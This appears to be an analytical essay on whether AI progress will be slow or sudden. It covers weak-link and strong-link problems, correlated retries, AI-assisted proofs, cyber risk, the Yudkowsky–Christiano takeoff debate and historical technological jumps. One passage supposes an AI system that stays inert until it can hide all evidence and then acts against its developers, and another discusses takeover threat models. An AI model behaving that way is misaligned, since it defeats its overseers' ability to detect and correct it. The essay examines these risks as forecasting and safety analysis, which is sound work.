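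Korinek and colleagues note that AI has had little visible effect on overall employment so far, which fits either modest change or the very beginning of extreme change. Almost all of the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027. The next year or so of economic data may therefore be of little use in judging which path the economy is on.

Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks forward, because damage to a single link can do great harm. Curing a disease requires a long series of steps to go right, including trials that take years, whereas someone using a superhuman AI programmer to break into the financial system or a virology lab would need to find only one weakness.

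## Outcomes that depend on the strongest capability

Premise 1 of the weakest-link argument, that the whole needs every part, is false for some important outcomes. A country can win an Olympic race if its best runner is fast enough, however slow the others are. The blog Experimental History calls this a strong-link problem, because the result depends on the best part or attempt. Food safety, by contrast, is a weak-link problem, because it depends on the worst product. If an outcome of AI progress is a strong-link problem, it could happen while most capabilities still lag.

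Economists drew this distinction long ago. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared communities that get only the smallest of their members' contributions with communities that get the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives the example of city walls. A single wall protects a city only as well as its lowest point does, but if there are several walls, only the highest matters. In the second case,

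$$Y = \max(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n)$$

No positive value of σ in the CES function makes output depend only on the strongest part. Even when parts are perfect substitutes, the function sums their contributions, so the weaker ones still add to output.

The same field can contain both strong-link and weak-link problems. Experimental History argues that science is a strong-link problem, since good theories last and bad ones fade. One reader objected that doctors rely on large numbers of ordinary studies, so the quality of those studies matters too. An AI system that produced a great theory but ran drug trials carelessly would therefore help physics more than medicine.

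### Many attempts at the same problem

Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt at a strong-link problem has a 3 percent chance of success, 100 attempts will succeed at least once about 95 percent of the time. If the chance were only 1.5 percent, 200 attempts would give about the same result. More compute can therefore solve some problems before the underlying ability improves. By contrast, a process with 100 necessary steps works only about 5 percent of the time, even if each step works 97 percent of the time.

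But attempts by AI models are far from independent. An average success rate of 3 percent might mean that a model has a 3 percent chance on every problem, or that it always solves three problems in a hundred and never solves the other 97. In the second case, a hundred attempts at each problem would solve no more problems than one attempt at each.

Repeated attempts by real models are only partly independent. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of auditing tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69 percent of the time on a single attempt. With eight attempts, it passed 87 percent of the tasks at least once, whereas independent attempts would have given 99.99 percent. It passed 44 percent of the tasks all eight times, compared with about 5 percent if attempts were independent. Retrying helped only with the 43 percent of tasks that it passed on some attempts and failed on others.

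Switching to another model may not help much, because models tend to fail in the same places. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of 20 requests. Allowing eight attempts instead of one raised the share of chains completed by 12 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model, but every model failed 19 of the chains on every attempt. When two models both failed on a chain, they first went wrong at the same request 45 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected if their failures were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so switching between better models may help even less.

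A person or a test also has to identify the successful attempt. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a model tried each of a set of software problems up to 250 times. The share it solved at least once rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250, and automatic tests could identify the working solutions. In fields without such tests, the researchers chose answers by majority vote or with a model trained to score them, and results from both methods levelled off after several hundred attempts.

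*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. Some of that may be luck, since 15 guesses at a multiple-choice question will often include the right answer. Identifying the right answer among the 15 was harder. A majority vote did so on only 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

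An imperfect check sets its own limit. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that software tests can accept wrong solutions. Suppose a check always accepts a correct answer and accepts a wrong one with probability f. If a system keeps trying until the check accepts something, and each attempt is independent, the accepted answer is correct with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

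Suppose a system attempts a task repeatedly and submits the first answer that passes a check. If 3 percent of its attempts are correct, and the check passes every correct answer but also 5 percent of incorrect ones, a submitted answer has only a 38 percent chance of being correct. Allowing more attempts does not raise that chance. If the check passes only 0.1 percent of incorrect answers, the chance is 97 percent. A system that rarely succeeds therefore needs a very accurate check.

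Some checks are accurate but slow. The search for a drug is a strong-link problem because one good drug is enough, but the whole project still has to wait for clinical trials.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics suits repeated attempts unusually well because one correct proof settles a question and a computer can check the proof. Mathematicians can write a proof in the programming language Lean, which checks that each step follows from the ones before.

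In September 2026, OpenAI had an internal model attempt all the open Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations describing fluid flow can break down in a finite time. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated computing cost of $6 million to $10 million. OpenAI spent roughly as much again on other problems, but any failures there did not reduce the proof's value. The agents all ran the same model, so they did not amount to 10,000 independent attempts.

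A second result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that he published 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. The next day, the organisations that support Lean and its main library certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checking programs, two of which have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument.

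Lean checks only the exact statement in the code, so somebody must confirm that it is the right one. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the version in Lean's library. The certificate covers the original hypothesis but not the more general version he also claims to have proved. In December the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award him the prize, and no person fully understood the proof.

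The Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof compiled, and mathematicians generally believe the proof is correct. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

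These results are strong evidence against premise 1 for the narrow question of whether a mathematical statement is true. Claude did not need to be good at driving or selling software to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, or to do all the mathematics alone, since Alpöge steered it towards a promising approach. But a slow step remains if the goal is for people to understand fluids better. Mathematicians told NPR that they had learned very little so far from OpenAI's 166-page paper because it was so hard to read.

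### Harm from a few capabilities

Some kinds of harm also require only a few capabilities. Discussions of AI takeover often assume a superintelligence, which would be good at everything a takeover needs. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* also considers systems that have only the "crucial capabilities" for a catastrophe. He thinks these capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. The usual candidates are cyberattack, manipulation of people and biological weapons. A system could be dangerous in one of these areas while being bad at most jobs. How capable it would have to be depends on the strength of the world's defences.

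Sotala calls the risks disjunctive because any one of several routes could lead to disaster. The formula for repeated attempts applies here too, so five independent routes with a 10 percent chance each would give a 41 percent chance that at least one leads to disaster. In practice, the same safeguard might block several routes. Those routes would then tend to fail together, which would lower the total chance.

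Jones has argued that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its risks forward. Future Economist, a newsletter that reported on one of his lectures, makes the stronger claim that most of the benefits require automating every task in a chain, whereas harm can begin with the first limited use of AI. If so, someone who expects slow economic growth from AI still has a reason to invest in safety early.

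The contrast between benefits and harms is useful but too simple, because an outcome's timing depends on whether a few capabilities are enough to produce it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a benefit that did not have to wait for AI to improve at other tasks. Mass unemployment is a harm that probably would have to wait, since AI would need to do whole jobs.

Cyberattacks are probably the clearest example of a harm that could come early, because one weakness may be enough for an attack to succeed and an attacker often learns quickly whether an attempt worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found in May 2026 that progress on its cyber tasks was faster than the earlier trend. This is indirect evidence that cyber capability is running ahead of other abilities, because AISI compared progress on cyber tasks only with past progress on those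 tasks.

### Weak links in attacks

Real attacks have weak links too. Suppose an operation has ten necessary steps and the planners have an 80 percent chance of getting each one right. Their chance of success is about 11 percent, and AI that perfected one step would raise it only to 13 percent. Suppose another group has a 95 percent chance at each of nine steps but only a 5 percent chance at the tenth. Perfecting the tenth step would raise its chance of success from 3 percent to 63 percent. A single strong capability is therefore most dangerous when the people who get it already have everything else they need.

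Retrying is also riskier for an attacker than for a mathematician, because a failed attempt may alert the target. If each attempt has a 3 percent chance of success and a 9 percent chance of ending the whole campaign, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is at most 25 percent, however many attempts they are willing to make.

Defenders can also use AI. Varian models a contest in which each side compares the cost of effort with what it stands to gain. The attacker gives up if the defender has the lower ratio of cost to gain. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender must make the maximum effort and still faces attacks. AI that halved the cost of effort for both sides would not change which side had the lower ratio.

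But equal access to AI may not have equal effects. Varian also finds that when security depends on the least careful member of a group, larger groups tend to be less secure. AI might find a flaw in a program within minutes, but a large organisation would have to fix every computer that runs it, and an attacker might need only one that was missed.

The outcome also depends on whether the attacker needs a particular target. If 1,000 organisations each have an independent 1 percent chance of a breach, at least one breach is almost certain. Halving the risk would reduce the expected number of breaches from ten to five, but the chance of at least one would still be above 99 percent. An attacker who wanted to break into a specific bank would then have only a 0.5 percent chance of success. Better defences can therefore protect important targets well without preventing breaches in general.

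Hanson doubts that gains in mathematics and coding will spread quickly to other work, but he accepts that AI could be destabilising if one system became far better than the others at military and security uses of coding. In Overcoming Bias, he argues that this would matter much less if many firms offered similar abilities to most customers. This is a good reply to the fear that one company or country will gain a decisive advantage. It is less reassuring about terrorists or criminals, because wider access could give them abilities they could not have developed themselves.

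Hanson would require AI firms to carry insurance of about $100 billion for each possible disaster, so that policy does not depend on his own forecast. High premiums would force the firms to slow down or stop if insurers thought the risk was high, while development could continue almost unchanged if they thought it was low.

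## What happens when the last missing capability arrives

A part that holds everything else back can also cause a jump in output when somebody fixes it. Suppose a process needs ten parts. Nine can support an output of 100, and the tenth can support only 1. If the weakest part strictly limits output, the process produces 1, and improving any of the other nine changes nothing. If an invention then lifts the tenth part to 100, output rises a hundredfold at once.

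The premises of the weakest-link argument therefore predict slow progress only while the slowest-improving capability stays slow, and a larger jump the longer that lasts. If the nine good parts double each year while the tenth remains at 1, after three years they can support an output of 800. An invention that brought the tenth part level with them would then raise output 800-fold, and anyone who had watched only total output would have had no warning.

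### How large the jump would be

A strict minimum is an extreme assumption. The table shows total output when nine of the ten parts are at 100 and a CES function combines all ten with equal weights.

| σ | Tenth part at 1 | Tenth part at 10 | Tenth part at 100 | Gain from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict minimum) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 53 | 100 | 11 times |
| 1 | 63 | 79 | 100 | 1.6 times |
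| 2 | 83 | 87 | 100 | 1.2 times |

When σ is 1 or more, the nine good parts already deliver most of the output, so fixing the tenth adds little. When σ is 0.5, fixing the tenth part still raises output elevenfold, but improving it to just 10 out of 100 is enough for more than half of full output. These figures assume that the tenth part exists in some form. If it is missing, output is zero for any σ up to 1, so even a weak first version makes a huge proportional difference.

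The jump also requires the tenth part to improve suddenly. If that part doubles every year under the strict minimum, total output also doubles every year and takes almost seven years to reach 100. This growth is very fast but has no discontinuity. The jump is also smaller if a substitute is available. For example, if people can do the tenth part at a level of 30 until the invention arrives, the invention raises output only 3.3-fold.

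When several parts are missing, most of the gain comes from fixing the last one. Suppose σ is 0.5, five of the ten parts are at 1, and the other five are at 100, which gives an output of 2. Fixing four of the weak parts raises output to 9.2, and fixing the fifth raises it to 100. Researchers could therefore fix one gap after another and see disappointing results until the end, even though every fix was equally large.

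### The missing gear

Some people expect AI to lack one such component until late in its development, a position sometimes called the missing-gear view. By analogy, a steam locomotive without pistons moves only as fast as people can push it, perhaps 1 kilometre an hour. Adding pistons raises its top speed to 100 kilometres an hour, with no intermediate stage at which its top speed is 20.

Yudkowsky holds a view of this kind. In a debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he suggests that a human mind might consist of perception and imagination, a library of concepts, and memory for events and skills. He thinks chimpanzees have all of these and that humans added some ability to reflect. If AI researchers found the equivalent of that ability, they could quickly run the resulting system on 100 times as many chips, whereas evolution could not scale up a brain this way.

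His main evidence is how differently chimpanzees and humans have affected the world. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the design of a human brain, but they have had far less than 10 percent of the impact. Evolution added relatively few genes to get from a chimpanzee-like brain to a human one, so a small change must have been enough to make humans capable of nuclear physics and many other subjects that no ancestor needed.

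*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes a rough numerical comparison between the evolution of human intelligence and AI progress. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase produced a species that took over the world. That increase took about 7 million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of the history of AI research would be about one year, although there is little reason to think evolution and AI research move at the same relative pace.

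Yudkowsky concludes from this that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not be 95 percent as capable as one with all 20. He thinks business history supports this. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin.

Some of the thresholds Yudkowsky describes lie outside the AI system. Suppose a system would act against its developers if it could hide what it was doing. It does nothing while it can hide only 95 percent of the evidence, because the developers would catch it, but it may act once it can hide everything. A small improvement in one ability can then change its behaviour completely. Regulation can have a similar effect on economic data, since a government can keep driverless cars off the road for years after they work well. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay close to its trend until a catastrophe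 ends it.

He also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to k new ones, a single neutron leads to

$$k^n$$

neutrons in generation n. After 10,000 generations, that is about 22,000 neutrons if k is 1.001 and almost none if k is 0.999. So an AI system slightly better at improving itself might behave very differently from its predecessor.

The arithmetic is right, but crossing the threshold doesn't by itself make the change sudden. At a k of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. A bomb explodes quickly because k is well above 1 and each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. New generations of AI models take months. Crossing the threshold would look like a jump only if k quickly rose far above 1 or the generations became much shorter.

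### Christiano's reply

Christiano explained the chimpanzee case differently in his 2018 essay. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, and being better at science would have done little for either. Evolution could therefore go millions of years without making simple changes that would have made them much better at technology. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales could go from almost nothing to millions overnight once it set one up, but only because its chief executive had ignored profits for years.

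Christiano expects AI companies, because they want their systems to be useful, to notice a missing ability early and add a poor version of it as soon as that helps. Coey similarly argued against Jones and Tonetti that firms direct research at whatever task is the bottleneck. If both are right, the weakest-link argument is somewhat weaker both as a case for slow progress and as a case for a sudden jump, because the slowest capability doesn't stay slow for long and little unused ability builds up behind it. Anyone who predicts a long stall followed by a jump has to explain why researchers would make no useful progress on the missing ability for years and then solve it in one step.

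Yudkowsky accepts that progress should look somewhat different when people are aiming for general ability. But he replies that, whatever evolution was selecting for, at least one small change to a brain brought a very wide range of new abilities, and this is evidence about which designs are possible. Researchers might come across another such change before weaker systems have had time to transform the economy.

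That is a fair argument that a jump is possible, but a much weaker one that a jump is likely, since it rests heavily on a single case and early steam engines fit Christiano's account better. Thomas Newcomen's engines could pump water out of mines long before anyone built a steam engine good enough to pull a train. Owners of flooded mines would pay for a heavy, inefficient engine, so engineers had a reason to keep improving it.

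### The crossover

In the 2021 debate, Christiano said that progress depends on the sum of what people and AI systems contribute. He expected AI to overtake human researchers because its contribution, though smaller at first, grows faster. Suppose people contribute 1 unit and AI contributes an eighth of a unit, which doubles every year. Total research effort rises from 1.1 to 2 over three years and from 2 to 9 over the next three. The pace picks up noticeably around the point where the two contributions are equal, but there is no jump in any single year. Christiano expected AI's impact to take about a year to double at that stage, and he thought Yudkowsky's view implied a much shorter time.

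His ramp could still become very steep. He suggested that after AI first doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, the speed would grow without limit within twelve months of the first doubling. Real constraints would prevent that, but even a few such doublings would leave the world little time to adapt. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was close to that first doubling, but that developers as a whole were not.

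Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors. Christiano answered that he meant the gain in overall output after accounting for all the bottlenecks that occur in practice. If human gatekeepers were always the dominant bottleneck, the doubling would never come and his prediction would be wrong.

He also described a case in which he would expect a hard takeoff. If people would not or could not use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and that suddenly changed, progress could jump. Research could not close the gap gradually, because the missing part would be permission. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, this is one reason even Christiano, the leading defender of gradual takeoff, gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

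Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding predictions on which they disagreed, because both expected fairly steady progress until shortly before the end. They eventually bet on how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought an early win slightly more likely than Christiano did, and the 2025 results from Google and OpenAI favour him. But these results are weak evidence about takeoff, since fast progress in mathematics is compatible with either a sudden or a gradual one.

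### Ngo's criticism

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has questioned both steps in Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee argument. The first step is that human progress would have been smoother if evolution had been selecting for culture, meaning the ability to learn from others and build on what they know. But culture may become useful quite abruptly. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the expected number of attempts up to and including the first failure is

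$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

This is 10 when p is 90 percent, 20 when it is 95 percent and 100 when it is 99 percent. A steady improvement in copying could therefore have produced a rapidly growing gain, regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

The second step is that AI researchers will keep finding simple changes that make their systems much more useful. Ngo doubts this because whole fields sometimes overlook good ideas. For example, many AI researchers lost interest in neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a critique of early neural networks, in 1969. While a field overlooks an idea, computing power keeps getting cheaper. If an insight is worth more when researchers have more compute, discovering it late causes a bigger jump than discovering it early would have.

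Ngo considered his own arguments speculative, and they made him only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. But they show a limit to Christiano's reply. People can most easily invest in closing a gap they already know about, so heavy investment makes a sudden jump less likely when the missing capability is a recognised weakness. It does less to prevent a jump that comes from an idea nobody has thought to look for.

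### Whether AGI is a special case

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines eleven arguments for such a discontinuity and finds none of them convincing, but treats the question as open.

The argument from uneven skills closely resembles the missing-gear view. A system that replaces a person needs to be good enough at every part of the job, and by the time it is, it will probably be far better than people at some parts. For example, when driverless cars become safe enough for every road, they may already be much better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could then improve suddenly.

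AI Impacts replies that new kinds of machine replace old ones all the time, yet large discontinuities are rare. It adds that people can use a partly capable machine before it can do the whole job, as drivers already do with navigation software. But it concedes that some abilities are hard to share in this way. If a computer reacts very fast but can't drive safely, a human driver can't use its speed. The same problem would arise with an AI system that could do months of thinking in an hour but needed a person to approve every step.

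Another argument is that steady technical progress can cross a threshold where its value jumps, as when boats become good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts answers that if a gun that fires at 500 metres a second were a hundred times more useful than a slightly slower one, manufacturers would be willing to spend up to almost a hundred times as much to build it. The speed of guns might jump without a jump in value for money, because the better gun would also cost far more. Nuclear weapons offer some support. They were a vast jump in explosive power per kilogram, but there is no clear sign that the first ones were a jump in cost-effectiveness.

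The reply about guns works only if manufacturers can see the threshold and spend money to move towards it. It also doesn't address a jump in capability. Knowing that an AI system was expensive would do little to reassure someone worried about what it could do in the wrong hands.

AI Impacts is also not convinced that being able to copy AI systems cheaply would cause a jump, though copying can make an existing jump larger. A developer can run millions of copies of a new system soon after building the first, but the same is true of other software, and the new copies usually replace slightly worse software.

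### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked at 38 historical trends to find out how common jumps are. It measured each jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a record rises by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That increase would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so it arrived 95 years early. Jumps of more than ten years counted as substantial discontinuities, and those of more than 100 as large ones. The researchers called a jump robust if it was clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the earlier trend.

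| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of more than 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a robust jump of more than 100 years | 12 |
| Events that caused any jump of more than 10 years | 63 |
| Events that caused a robust jump of more than 100 years | 10 |

Large robust jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all progress in the average trend and occurred about once per thousand years of data. These figures probably overstate how common such jumps are, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. They found no jump of more than ten years in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a competition in 2012. But the image data went back only two years.

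A comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities* stresses that the AI Impacts survey can't show how common jumps are in technology generally. It also compares the survey with another list of candidate technologies. Eight technologies appear in both. The other list rated almost all of them as plausible big discontinuities, but AI Impacts found jumps in only three. Inventions that look sudden in hindsight often turn out to continue a trend once somebody collects the data.

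The survey's definition also suits slow technologies better than AI. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is a billion-fold increase, so almost any imaginable jump would be too small to count. A jump worth two years of progress would be 64-fold, enough to turn a time horizon of 16 hours into about six months of full-time work. That could matter enormously for takeoff, but the survey gives no base rate for jumps of that size.

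### Planes, missiles and missing range

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten largest robust events, and at least two fit the missing-gear pattern well. One is the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Until 1919 the fastest way across was by ship. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed that the fastest liners reached in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But early planes could not fly far enough, so 16 years of improvements in their speed did not make the crossing any faster. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown had a plane with enough range, they crossed about four times faster than the best liner.

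Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957. An unpowered missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was bound to be far faster than any plane. Grace notes that someone watching both trends could have predicted this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and physics fixed the speed needed for the crossing.

In both cases, a weak version of the missing part was useless for the job. A plane that can fly only 80 percent of the way across an ocean can't carry any passengers across it. Yet the same planes were useful over shorter distances, which gave engineers a reason to keep improving them. So a technology can improve smoothly for years in the uses it already has and still become useful for a new one suddenly.

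Other events in the survey have different explanations. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about five times heavier than any earlier ship, apparently because its designer thought such a large ship was a good idea, and it lost money for years. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air in 1918, but it may have been feasible earlier and not worth building. These jumps depend on someone deciding to spend a great deal on one unusual goal, so they aren't evidence of a missing component.

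### From the spread of tasks to the length of takeoff

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) gives a way to calculate how long the last stretch would take. It ranks tasks by the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) that an AI system needs to do them. The length of takeoff is the time developers need to go from enough effective compute for AI to do 20 percent of tasks, weighted by economic value, to enough for it to do all of them.

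Davidson's central guess was that the second level is 10,000 times the first. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, crossing the gap would take four years. The three-year forecast reported in Astral Codex Ten implies average growth of about 22-fold a year. Growth speeds up during the crossing because AI takes over some of the research and its success attracts more investment.

A much narrower gap in training compute would look like a jump. If quadrupling a model's size took it from chimpanzee-like to human-like ability, and training compute had to rise with the square of size, the gap would be only 16-fold. If compute grew tenfold a year, developers would cross that gap in about 14 months, or sooner if AI was already helping. Part of the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky is therefore about how much more training compute transformative systems need than useful ones.

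The framework is less helpful if AI lacks an ability that more compute and gradually better algorithms can't supply. Ranking tasks by effective compute assumes that some amount of it is enough to automate each one. If one essential ability needs a new idea, AI could pass the level expected for full automation and remain stuck, then reach full automation as soon as somebody had the idea.

Davidson's later work gives more attention to a faster path. In 2025 he gave a 10 to 40 percent chance to a software intelligence explosion that would bring a 100,000-fold increase within a year, ten times the gap in his earlier model. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because AI may already have crossed some of the gap when such an explosion begins. But he evidently takes a final stretch of less than a year seriously, though he doesn't think it is the most likely outcome.

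### Continual learning as a candidate for the last gap

Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from experience after training, as a new employee does in the first months of a job. Current language models mostly lack it. They can use the information they are given, but their network does not change as they work, and GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that the lack of continual learning is a major reason models that do well on tests are still hard to use as employees. He expects their economic value to jump once developers solve the problem. He also expects a rather broken early version of continual learning to appear first, because companies have a strong incentive to release one.

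Whether the gain would come suddenly depends largely on how useful that early version is. Suppose a system learns a fixed number of lessons each week and keeps a share r of its existing stock from one week to the next. In the long run, the stock it can draw on is

$$\frac{\text{lessons per week}}{1-r}$$

With no retention, the system has one week's worth of lessons. At 90 percent it has ten weeks' worth, and at 99 percent it has a hundred, so each improvement multiplies the stock by ten. Even poor retention is therefore useful, which favours a gradual ramp, but the later improvements could be very valuable and might arrive quickly.

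Results from 2026 suggest that partial memory helps. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that preserved its earlier reasoning, which is a small example of one added part letting a model use ability it already had. But remembering earlier moves in a game is much easier than learning a company's habits over six months, and we can't tell from the scores whether such workarounds will be enough for that.

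Some jobs would gain more than others from better retention. A translator with no memory of last month can still translate a contract, and a colleague can supply a list of preferred terms. An AI system that manages a long project may be nearly useless if it repeatedly forgets why the team rejected an earlier plan, because somebody has to check everything it does. Employers might not trust a system to do such work alone until its retention passes a threshold. Many of these jobs could then become automatable within a short period.

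Copying could amplify the effect. If a thousand copies of a system worked in a thousand offices and could pool what they learned, each would gain a thousand weeks of experience every week, which no human employee can do. Pooling might arrive gradually, though, since lessons from one office may be wrong in another or too confidential to share.

Memory is also unlikely to be the only remaining gap. In the example with five weak parts, fixing any one of them first raised output by less than a quarter. Continual learning would have a similarly limited effect on work for which AI still lacks something else, such as physical skill or a licence to sign off on decisions. A sudden gain is most plausible in office work where AI's only remaining weakness is that it can't remember the job.
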